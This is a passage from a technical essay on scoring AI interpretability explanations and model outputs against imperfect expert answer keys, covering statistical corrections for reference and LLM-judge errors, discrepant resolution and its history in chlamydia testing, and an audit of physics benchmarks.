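One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that explanations need not be unique. An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. This is reasonable for someone using an explanation, but it means that an answer key for scoring explanations must accept more than one.

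Another reply is that apparent rivals may be versions of the same explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate equivalence by comparing the networks' internal representations. To test the method, they built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four algorithms that sort the list and two that count. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So if a network sorts, an explanation that gets the sorting order wrong may be much closer to the truth than one that describes counting.

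*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this reply in larger models. It reports 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, some found using common words and others using rare words. The circuits differed, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests can detect distinct mechanisms when they exist.

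Mahale found less agreement in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The study varied seven analysis choices, using options from published software, and 7,561 combinations produced a statement about the model. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one attributed the behavior to early layers and the other to late layers. Agreement between circuits on which prompts they got right was also close to chance (a kappa of 0.015).

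That kappa is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits this small were right about half the time, so they hardly explain the behavior. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, and two such circuits would agree on about 90% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. A fairer test is to compare circuits of equal size only on which layers matter most, and 27% of pairs still disagreed on that.

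### What to do when two explanations both pass

The evaluator should first look for an experiment on which the two explanations predict different results, and add that prediction to the list of claims. If none of the experiments declared in advance can separate them, both should get full credit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, rather than an arbitrary one. New interventions on the network are more useful for narrowing that set than choosing the simplest explanation or asking fewer questions. Choosing the simplest may not single one out, because several can be equally simple, and asking fewer questions rules out fewer explanations.

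Two explanations can also both be true when the network has redundant pathways, each able to produce the behavior alone. "Circuit A is sufficient" and "circuit B is sufficient" can then both hold, but "circuit A is necessary" is false if B can take over. The claims should therefore list sufficiency and necessity separately.

### Three sources of a lost mark

A system loses a mark when the judge decides that its answer differs from the reference answer. The system may have erred, the judge may have misread one of the answers, or the reference may be defective. Two checks separate these cases:

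1. Reread both answers. If they agree on the claim, the judge erred, and no experiment is needed.
2. If they differ, test the claim on the model with the inputs and pass mark fixed earlier. If the result supports the reference, the system erred. If it supports the system, the reference is defective.

The agent and the experts do disagree on claim 3, about head (9,9), so a judge is right to note the disagreement. The swapping experiment then tests which of them is correct. The experts did not address claim 5. If the agent loses a mark for including it and it turns out to be true, the mark was lost because the reference is incomplete.

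A vague marking rule can make it hard to tell judge errors from reference defects. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) studied programs that check answers to mathematical and scientific questions. For example, whether "1 + 3.14" matches "1 + π" depends on whether the question asks for an exact value. They improved their checker and then examined 80 of its remaining disagreements with the human labels. In 53 cases the label was faulty or the question was ambiguous, and in 27 the checker was wrong. The share of checker errors would probably be higher in an ordinary sample, because they had already corrected many such errors.

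## How wrong reference answers change a system's score

Wrong reference answers distort a system's score by an amount that depends on how often the experts are wrong, how often the system is wrong, and what share of the claims are true.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 claims about a model, and 600 of them are true. The experts have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, so they label 540 of the 600 true claims true and 340 of the 400 false claims false. The system under test is better than the experts, with 0.95 on both measures.

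Suppose also that the system is right about 95% of the true claims whether or not the experts got them right, and likewise for the false claims. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It means that of the 600 true claims, both the experts and the system say "true" on 600 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 513. The other counts follow in the same way:

| Experts say | System says | True claims | False claims | Total |
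|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 513 | 3 | 516 |
| True | False | 27 | 57 | 84 |
| False | True | 57 | 17 | 74 |
| False | False | 3 | 323 | 326 |

The system agrees with the experts on 516 + 326 = 842 claims, so it scores 84.2%, although it judges 95% of the claims correctly. On 114 of the 158 claims where it loses a mark, the system is right and the experts are wrong.

A perfect system would agree with the experts only on the 880 claims they got right, so it would score lower than a system that copied every expert answer and got full marks.

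| System | Actual accuracy | Score against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 88.0% |
| System under test | 95% | 84.2% |
| Copy of the experts | 88% | 100% |

Ranking by score therefore puts the least accurate of the three systems first. Any system that scores above 88% here must be repeating some of the experts' mistakes.

### The general formulas

Write Se and Sp for the system's sensitivity and specificity, Se<sub>R</sub> and Sp<sub>R</sub> for those of the reference answers, and π for prevalence, the share of claims that are true. With independent errors, the agreement rate is

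$$\pi\,[\mathrm{Se}_R\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\mathrm{Se}_R)(1-\mathrm{Se})] + (1-\pi)\,[\mathrm{Sp}_R\,\mathrm{Sp} + (1-\mathrm{Sp}_R)(1-\mathrm{Sp})]$$

The first bracket covers the true claims, where the two agree if both are right or both are wrong. The second does the same for the false claims.

If the system is equally accurate on true and false claims, this becomes much simpler. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy and $r$ the experts' accuracy. Then

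$$\text{agreement rate} = (1-r) + (2r-1)\,a$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.88, so the agreement rate is 0.12 + 0.76$a$. Each extra point of real accuracy adds only 0.76 points to the score, so improving from 90% to 95% raises the score from 80.4% to 84.2%. Any system that is right more than half the time will score below its real accuracy if its errors are independent of the experts'. The dental product described earlier looked better than it was, so it probably shared many of the experts' mistakes.

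Sensitivity and specificity need their own formulas. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived them after reading a study of a brain scan for one form of dementia. That study's reference standard, a set of diagnostic criteria, had a sensitivity of only 0.83. In terms of proportions, the sensitivity that an evaluator would measure against an imperfect reference is

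$$\text{apparent Se} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{Se}_R\,\mathrm{Se} + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{Sp}_R)(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\pi\,\mathrm{Se}_R + (1-\pi)(1-\mathrm{Sp}_R)}$$

and the specificity is

$$\text{apparent Sp} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Sp}_R\,\mathrm{Sp} + \pi(1-\mathrm{Se}_R)(1-\mathrm{Se})}{(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Sp}_R + \pi(1-\mathrm{Se}_R)}$$

The first formula can be read as a weighted average. Of the 600 claims that the experts call true, 90% really are true, and the system calls 95% of those true. The other 10% are false, and the system calls only 5% of those true. The apparent sensitivity is therefore 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. The same reasoning gives an apparent specificity of 81.5%.

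### How the share of true claims matters

The next table keeps the error rates of the experts and the system fixed and changes only the share of claims that are true.

| Share of claims that are true | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Agreement rate | A perfect system's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| 30% | 69.8% | 90.7% | 82.9% | 86.5% |
| 60% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 84.2% | 88.0% |
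| 90% | 93.4% | 48.7% | 85.6% | 89.5% |

The system's real sensitivity is 95% in every row, but the measured value ranges from 41% to 93%. When only 100 of 1,000 claims are true, the experts call 225 claims true, and 135 of those are false. The system correctly rejects nearly all of the 135, and each rejection counts as a miss. The agreement rate barely changes, so an evaluator who reported only that rate would not notice the problem.

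This matters for evaluators who add false claims to a list to measure specificity. If they add 1,000 false claims to the example's 1,000 claims, the share of true claims drops to 30%. If the experts make mistakes on the new claims at the same rate as before, the system's apparent sensitivity falls from 86% to 70%, even though the system has not changed. Apparent sensitivities are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of true claims.

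### Correcting the score when the experts' error rates are known

An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can work backward to the system's real ones. In the example, the system calls 590 claims true, and the experts disagree on 74 of these. Let $x$ be the number of true claims among the 590 and $y$ the number of false ones. The experts reject 10% of true claims and 85% of false ones, which gives two equations:

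$$x + y = 590$$

$$0.10x + 0.85y = 74$$

The solution is $x$ = 570 and $y$ = 20. The evaluator also needs $T$, the total number of true claims. The experts call 600 claims true. These are 90% of the true claims plus 15% of the false ones, so 0.90$T$ + 0.15(1,000 − $T$) = 600, which gives $T$ = 600. The system's sensitivity is therefore 570/600 = 95%, and its specificity is 380/400 = 95%.

Two groups of statisticians, Gart and Buck and later Staquet and colleagues, turned this reasoning into formulas. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, showed that the two versions are equivalent. For the example, they give

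$$\mathrm{Se} = \frac{590 \times 0.85 - 74}{600 - 1{,}000 \times 0.15} = \frac{427.5}{450} = 0.95$$

$$\mathrm{Sp} = \frac{410 \times 0.90 - 84}{1{,}000 \times 0.90 - 600} = \frac{285}{300} = 0.95$$

In the second line, 410 is the number of claims the system labels false, and 84 is how many of those the experts label true.

The correction can be large. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied it to a test for precancerous cells in people with HIV. Researchers had compared the test with biopsies, which have a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of about 91%. The correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%, and its estimated specificity from 89% to 96%.

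They also tried a formula by Brenner, which lowered the sensitivity to 50%. They concluded it was a worse correction, but Sherwin suspects they misread Brenner, whose equations calculate the apparent values from the real ones. The algebra supports Sherwin, since the formula they used for Brenner's method is the one given above for apparent sensitivity. Applying it to already distorted scores distorts them again. In the 1,000-claim example, it would lower the sensitivity from 86% to 79%, further from the real 95%. An evaluator can catch this mistake by testing the formula on invented data where the right answer is known.

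### When the assumed error rates are slightly wrong

The corrected sensitivity depends on the experts' assumed specificity, and the corrected specificity depends on their assumed sensitivity. The table shows the corrected scores for the same 1,000 claims under different assumptions. The experts' real rates are 0.90 and 0.85.

| Assumed sensitivity and specificity of the experts | Corrected sensitivity of the system | Corrected specificity of the system |
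|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.93 and 0.88 | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.92 and 0.87 | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.88 and 0.83 | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.87 and 0.82 | 97.6% | 101.0% |

Overestimating the experts' accuracy leaves some of the distortion in the system's score, while underestimating it makes the system look better than it is. Misestimating the experts' sensitivity by two points changes the system's specificity by three to four points, and underestimating it by three points produces an impossible result.

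In this example, any assumed expert sensitivity below 516/590, or 87.5%, gives a system specificity above 100%. This impossible value means that the assumed rates are wrong, the errors are not independent, or the sample is too small. Such values are easy to miss after rounding. In one of Sherwin's own examples, the reported specificity is 1.00, but the formula gives 1.015.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, using 200 random samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 1,000. The method was accurate on average when errors were independent, whether the new test was better or worse than the reference. They recommend more than 200 cases when the new test is better, which is the situation considered here. The method produced impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases were positive, and when 1% were positive, the average estimated sensitivity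 was about five trillion.

The 1,000-claim example shows how such a number can arise. If only 10 claims were true, the experts would call about 158 claims true, and about 149 of those would be mistakes. The formula for sensitivity would then divide by 158 minus 150, or about 8. The number of claims that the experts call true varies by about 11 by chance from sample to sample, so the divisor can easily be near zero or negative.

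The method also failed in simulations where the two tests tended to make the same mistakes. In the worked example, it would estimate a sensitivity of 113% for a system that copied the experts.

The correction is hard to apply to explanations of AI models, mainly because it requires knowing the experts' error rates to within a couple of percentage points, and nobody knows them that precisely. An evaluator who re-tests 100 true claims and finds that the experts judged 90 of them correctly knows the experts' sensitivity only to within about six points either way. Getting within one point takes about 3,500 true claims, and with that many re-tested, it would be simpler to score the system on them directly. The correction is most useful when many systems will be scored against the same answer key, because one re-test covers all of them. Otherwise, an evaluator can still use it to show how the result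 changes over a plausible range of expert error rates.

### The judge's errors

The calculation so far has ignored the mistakes that the judge makes when it compares the system's answers with the experts' answers. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real matches that it marks as matches, and its specificity is the share of real mismatches that it marks as mismatches.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. In the worked example, the system actually matches the experts on 84.2% of claims, so the judge marks 0.90 × 84.2% + 0.30 × 15.8% = 80.5% as matches. A perfect system would score 82.8%, and a copy of the experts would score 90%. Together, errors in the reference answers and errors by the judge shrink a five-point improvement in real accuracy to 2.3 points.

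A judge's errors can raise or lower a system's score, depending on how good the system is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the same two error rates. When the real match rate is below 75%, this judge gives a score that is too high, because it accepts so many mismatches. Above 75%, the score is too low.

A judge that has to pick one expert description from a list may have especially low specificity. With only two descriptions to choose from, as in the date-range circuit, a judge would credit about half of the explanations that fit neither if it guessed in those cases.

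Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the judge marks as matches, $\theta$ the real share, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge marks

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

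$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.805 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 84.2%. To find $q_1$ and $q_0$, people mark a sample of the comparisons by hand (the calibration set) and check how often the judge agrees with them. The formula uses the two rates separately, so a single figure such as kappa is not enough.

The result, 84.2%, is still only the rate of agreement with the experts. To get the system's real accuracy of 95%, the evaluator also has to correct for the experts' errors. The evaluator can first apply the Rogan–Gladen formula separately to the 600 claims the experts call true and the 400 they call false. This recovers the 516 and 326 agreements, which the evaluator then uses to correct for the experts' errors.

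### How precise the corrected score is

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is called Youden's index, or $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that is equally likely to label a match or a mismatch as a match. Because the formula divides by $J$, small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the score when the judge is weak.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this estimator with prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's average error directly instead of using the two error rates. If people's match rate on the calibration set is 3.7 points higher than the judge's, the evaluator adds 3.7 points to the judge's overall score. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the people's match rate and uses the judge to adjust it, making a smaller adjustment when the judge is worse.

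The table shows the margins of a 95% confidence interval for the worked example, in percentage points, calculated with the variance formulas from both papers. The judge marks 1,000 comparisons. A person marks 200 others chosen at random, and 168 of those 200 are real matches.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | $J$ | Uncorrected score | Margin with Rogan–Gladen | Margin with PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
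| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.9 | 80.8% | ±4.3 | ±3.3 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.6 | 80.5% | ±8.6 | ±4.4 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.3 | 65.3% | ±23.6 | ±4.9 |

The person's 200 marks alone would give a margin of ±5.1, so the Rogan–Gladen score with the second judge is less precise than a score based only on those marks.

Tests with real judges gave similar results. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. No judge was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than a score based on the human votes alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

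In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions. Using a judge would have saved human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly, so a judge can look accurate just by accepting most answers.

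Chen and colleagues prove that even basic prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the calibration set doesn't need a representative share of matches. An evaluator might deliberately collect as many mismatches as matches, to measure both error rates well. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased in this case, while prediction-powered inference does not. In the worked example, with the second judge and an evenly split calibration set, basic prediction-powered inference would give 70.5% instead of 84.2%.

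Some methods also steady the estimate when human labels are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score and the judge's error rates together, but allows only error rates within a range the human labels support. This can introduce some bias, but it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

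### When a judge's error rates do not carry over

All of this assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the test as in the calibration set. If the judge is calibrated only once, that may not hold for every system, because different systems write differently. For example, a judge may recognize a correct explanation in one short sentence but miss the same explanation in a long paragraph.

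Suppose two systems both match the experts on 84.2% of claims. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for the first system, which the evaluator used for calibration, but 0.80 for the second. Its specificity is 0.70 for both. The uncorrected scores are 80.5% and 72.1%. Correcting both with the first system's rates gives 84.2% and 70.2%, which widens the gap even though the systems match the experts equally often.

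Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give a formula for this error. If the calibration set gives a sensitivity of $q_1$ and a specificity of $q_0$, but the real rates for a particular system are $q_1'$ and $q_0'$, the corrected score is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(q_1' - q_1) + (1-\theta)(q_0 - q_0')}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the second system, this error is 0.842 × (−0.10)/0.60, or −14 points. The formula divides by $J$ again, so a weak judge magnifies this error too, but a larger calibration set doesn't reduce it.

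Judges' error rates can differ by much more than that. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long records probably come from harder tasks, so length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps could still lose marks for it. In the same analysis, calibrating the judges on all the agents but one and applying the correction to that one gave scores that were off by between +10 and −19 points.

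Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated test with four agents. Correcting all four agents' scores with the same error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict is not a reliable fix either, because if the judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of record, the majority will be wrong even more often.

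Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49, so it made the wrong conclusion look more certain. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

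Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each system before sharing a calibration set. Passing this check does not guarantee a sound comparison. On math questions, the measured difference in $J$ was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points.

The safer method is to hand-check a random sample of each system's own comparisons, but every new system then needs new human labels. In the four-agent test, this method kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. In a separate simulation with more varied records, checking 12% of them kept the typical error at about two points.

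### Mistakes in the calibration labels

The people who calibrate the judge can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues point out that the measured error rates then describe how often the judge disagrees with those people, not how often it is wrong. This is a particular danger when evaluators use expert answers to calibrate a model that judges whether a claim is true, rather than whether two answers match.

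Suppose such a judge correctly labels 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones. Calibrating it against the experts in the worked example would give a measured sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.815, the same as for the system under test. In a new set of claims where 30% are true, the judge would label 32% as true. The Rogan–Gladen formula would change that nearly correct figure to 20% if the evaluator used the measured rates, and to 30% if the evaluator used the judge's real rates.

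Choi and colleagues show how to recover the judge's real rates if the labelers' error rates are known and independent of the judge's. Knowing those rates again requires someone to establish the truth for a sample of claims. If the evaluator has only one label of unknown reliability per claim, they cannot determine the real accuracy from the data without further assumptions.

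## Re-checking disagreements, and why agreements must be re-checked too

An evaluator who does not know the experts' error rates can look for the individual claims the experts got wrong. Where the system and the experts disagree, one of them must be wrong, so those claims are the obvious ones to check. But checking only those claims misses every mistake that both made, and the system still gets credit for those mistakes.

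### How discrepant resolution works

Medical statisticians call this method discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. It has four steps:

1. Compare the system's verdict with the experts' verdict on every claim.
2. Send the claims on which they disagree to an arbiter, a more trusted check. ("Testing explanations on the model itself and on planted behaviors" covers which experiments can do this job.)
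3. Where the arbiter supports the system, change the reference answer.
4. Score the system again, using the changed answers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the system judged 95% correctly but agreed with the experts on only 842, so it scored 84.2%. Suppose the arbiter is never wrong. It checks the 158 disagreements and finds that the system was right on 114 of them. The new score is (842 + 114)/1,000 = 95.6%, very close to the true 95%.

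People like the method because it removed nearly all of the distortion with 158 checks instead of 1,000, and the evaluator didn't have to know anyone's error rates. It also seems fair, because the system gets back exactly the marks it lost to expert mistakes.

The extra 0.6 points come from six claims that the system and the experts both got wrong. Nobody sent these to the arbiter, so they still count as correct. With a perfect arbiter, it is always true that

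$$\text{resolved score} = \text{real accuracy} + \text{share of claims that both got wrong}$$

The second term is small here because the system is accurate and its errors are independent of the experts' errors. The evaluator cannot tell from the disagreements whether both of these things are true.

### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Medical researchers argued about this method in the 1990s, mostly over tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The reference standard was culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's sample. If the bacterium grows, the patient is almost certainly infected. But it often fails to grow, so culture misses many infections.

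Companies then introduced tests that copy the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. These tests found infections that culture had missed, which counted as false positives. Researchers therefore re-tested the samples that were positive on the DNA test but negative on culture, and they often used a second DNA test to do so. They reclassified the confirmed cases as infected and recalculated each new test's sensitivity and specificity.

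Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), objected that this procedure was biased toward the new test. The new test's result decided which samples were retested, and a second DNA test might repeat the first one's errors. William Miller and Alexander McAdam later criticized the method on similar grounds.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended discrepant analysis. They compared its bias with the bias from trusting culture alone, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. For specificity, discrepant analysis had only a small bias, generally smaller than that of culture. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture's own specificity was 100% or slightly less.

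An invented example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people are infected. Culture detects 80% of the infections and the DNA test detects 90%. The DNA test's specificity is 99%, the two tests err independently, and the arbiter makes no errors. As in the chlamydia studies, researchers re-test only people who are positive on the DNA test and negative on culture.

| Culture's specificity | Sensitivity against culture | Sensitivity after re-testing | Specificity against culture | Specificity after re-testing |
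|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 72.9% | 77.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The DNA test's real sensitivity is 90% and its real specificity is 99%, so re-testing corrects the specificity in both rows. If culture never gives a false positive, the original sensitivity was already right. Re-testing then makes it slightly too high, because it adds 90 infected people who had all tested positive on the DNA test. If culture is falsely positive for 1% of uninfected people, 95 uninfected people count as infected. The DNA test is correctly negative for 94 of them, but each of those results counts as a miss. Re-testing people with a positive culture and a negative DNA test as well would remove those 94 misses and give a sensitivity of 91.9%.

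Someone scoring an interpretability agent could easily repeat the one-sided re-check by checking only the findings that the agent reports and the experts do not. In the 1,000-claim example, this would raise the system's measured sensitivity from 86.0% to only 87.2%, when its true sensitivity is 95%. The system would still be marked wrong for rejecting 57 false claims that the experts had accepted. The one-sided re-check also suits AI explanations even less than it suited chlamydia tests, because experts' positive claims are less reliable than a positive culture.

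The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, sided with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. In its example, a new test agrees with an older one on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). A perfect arbiter checks the nine disagreements and supports the new test in eight. Counting those eight as agreements raises the agreement rate to 219 of 220 (99.5%).

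However, the two tests are both wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree. Six of the seven have the disease, and both tests missed it. The revised table would put the new test's sensitivity at 98% (45/46), when it is really 86% (44/51). This error is hard to see in the overall agreement rate because most of the patients are healthy.

FDA also notes that the revised agreement rate can never be lower than the original, because the arbiter can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. In the 1,000-claim example, even settling the 158 disagreements by coin flip would raise the system's score from 84.2% to about 92.1%. A higher score after re-checking is therefore not evidence that the re-check was sound.

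The guidance allows researchers to investigate disagreements, but recommends reporting the arbiter's findings beside the original table without changing it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023), for example, which assessed a test for infections in joint fluid, the researchers investigated discrepancies and reported what they found, but did not recalculate the test's performance. Researchers are evidently still tempted to recalculate, because *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) still uses discrepant testing as an example of how bias enters a study.

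### When the original score is closer to the truth

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, found that discrepant resolution does not always improve on doing nothing. The resolved figures are never lower than the original ones, but either can be closer to the truth, depending on the pattern of the reference test's errors.

For accuracy on true-or-false claims with a perfect arbiter, the original score is closer to the truth than the resolved score if the system is right on some, but fewer than two-thirds, of the claims the experts got wrong. Above two-thirds, the resolved score is closer. Re-checking only the disagreements therefore works best when the system is already known to be right on most of the claims the experts got wrong, but that is usually what the evaluator is trying to find out.

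The next table shows the method applied to four systems. The last column uses an arbiter biased toward the system, one that supports the system in half the cases where the system is wrong and the experts are right.

| System | Real accuracy | Score against the experts | Resolved by a perfect arbiter | Resolved by an arbiter that favors the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
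| System under test | 95% | 84.2% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
| Copy of the experts | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 78.0% |

The system that copies the experts never disagrees with them, so the arbiter never checks its answers. It keeps its full marks and ties with the perfect system. The coin-flipping system's original score was correct, but re-checking only the disagreements raises it by six points. The system disagrees with the experts on 500 claims and gains credit for the 60 it got right. It also keeps credit for the 60 claims that it and the experts both got wrong, because the arbiter doesn't check agreements.

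An arbiter that favors the system inflates the score most when the system is poor, because a poor system makes more mistakes for the arbiter to accept. The coin-flipping system, for example, gains 28 points. An arbiter might favor the system if the arbiter is a similar language model with similar blind spots, or a person who has just read the system's confident explanation.

Discrepant resolution can also distort later comparisons if the evaluator reuses the changed answer key for other systems. After a perfect arbiter settles the 158 disagreements, only six errors remain in the key, but the system under test made the same six mistakes. A second system that is also 95% accurate, with independent errors, would score 94.5% on this key, against 95.6% for the first. With the arbiter that favors the first system, the scores would be 92.5% and 97.8%, even though the two systems are equally accurate.

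### The audit of physics benchmarks

AI researchers now often re-check a benchmark's answer key when strong models appear to fail. In a large recent example, Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to audit six sets of physics questions because reported scores seemed too low given how well the models performed in physicists' own work (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026).

For four of the sets, the physicists looked only at the 250 of 502 questions where every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The model had up to five attempts per question on two of these sets and one on the other two. The physicists attributed 143 of the 250 rejections to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the judge, and only 12 to the model.

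Many of the faults were obvious. One reference answer was −√2 for a ratio that cannot be negative; the model had answered 2 − √2. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distances or times. An automatic judge gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was the same value written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

The other two sets, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, had a different audit. The physicists reviewed every question they took on, whatever the model had answered, and repaired faulty questions where they could. In the other four sets, they dropped the faulty questions. These are GPT-5.6-Sol's scores:

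| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Questions scored before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56, all rejected | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74, all rejected | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22, all rejected | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 98, all rejected | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
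| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The four audits of rejected questions are a form of discrepant resolution, and they left 252 accepted questions unexamined. CMT-Benchmark suggests that some of these may be faulty too. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had at least one accepted answer in four attempts on 36 of the 50 questions and failed the other 14 every time. The physicists found faults in 30 of the 50. So the model had been given credit on at least 16 faulty questions, which an audit of rejected questions would have missed.

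The model may still have deserved credit on some faulty questions, because many of the faults were missing assumptions and it may have guessed what the author intended. Matching a wrong formula or number by luck is also hard, so the model probably got credit for few wrong answers on questions that ask for one. Lucky matches are easier on multiple-choice questions, and easier still on true-or-false claims about a neural network.

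Ansari and colleagues also avoided one weakness of ordinary discrepant resolution by using one set of runs to choose questions for review and new runs to calculate the scores. A model that had matched a wrong answer by luck would probably not do so again. But new runs do not help if the model makes the same mistake as the reference every time.

Using one model's rejections to choose the questions might also have favored that model. Of the three models in the main comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first on two of the four sets before the audit, second on one and last on one. Afterward it ranked first on all four. This doesn't prove bias, because the researchers also changed the judge, and GPT-5.6-Sol had already ranked first on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. Still, the physicists had no comparable list of questions that only the other models had failed.

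On those four sets, the reviewers could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, either of which might have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions, and their labels conflicted on 56, which went to a third review. In 22 of these conflicts, only one of the two reviewers had blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, the number of rejections it caused would rise from 12 to at most 34 of the 250. The exact count of 12 is therefore uncertain, but the finding that most rejections were not the model's fault is fairly reliable.

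Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that their before and after scores are for different questions, that the repairs involved judgment, and that they had too few specialists to review all of CritPt. They add that for many of the dropped questions the model had found the correct solution and the reference was wrong, so they were not simply dropping questions the model could not solve.

The CritPt scores need particular care because the physicists did not have the official answers and worked out their own. With these answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions even before any repairs, so most of the rise from 32.3% came from a different way of grading. CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison of the six, since it used the same judge throughout and kept 49 of 50 questions. Its rise of 26 points is good evidence that faulty questions and answers can hide a large part of a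 model's ability.

### Other re-checks of answer keys

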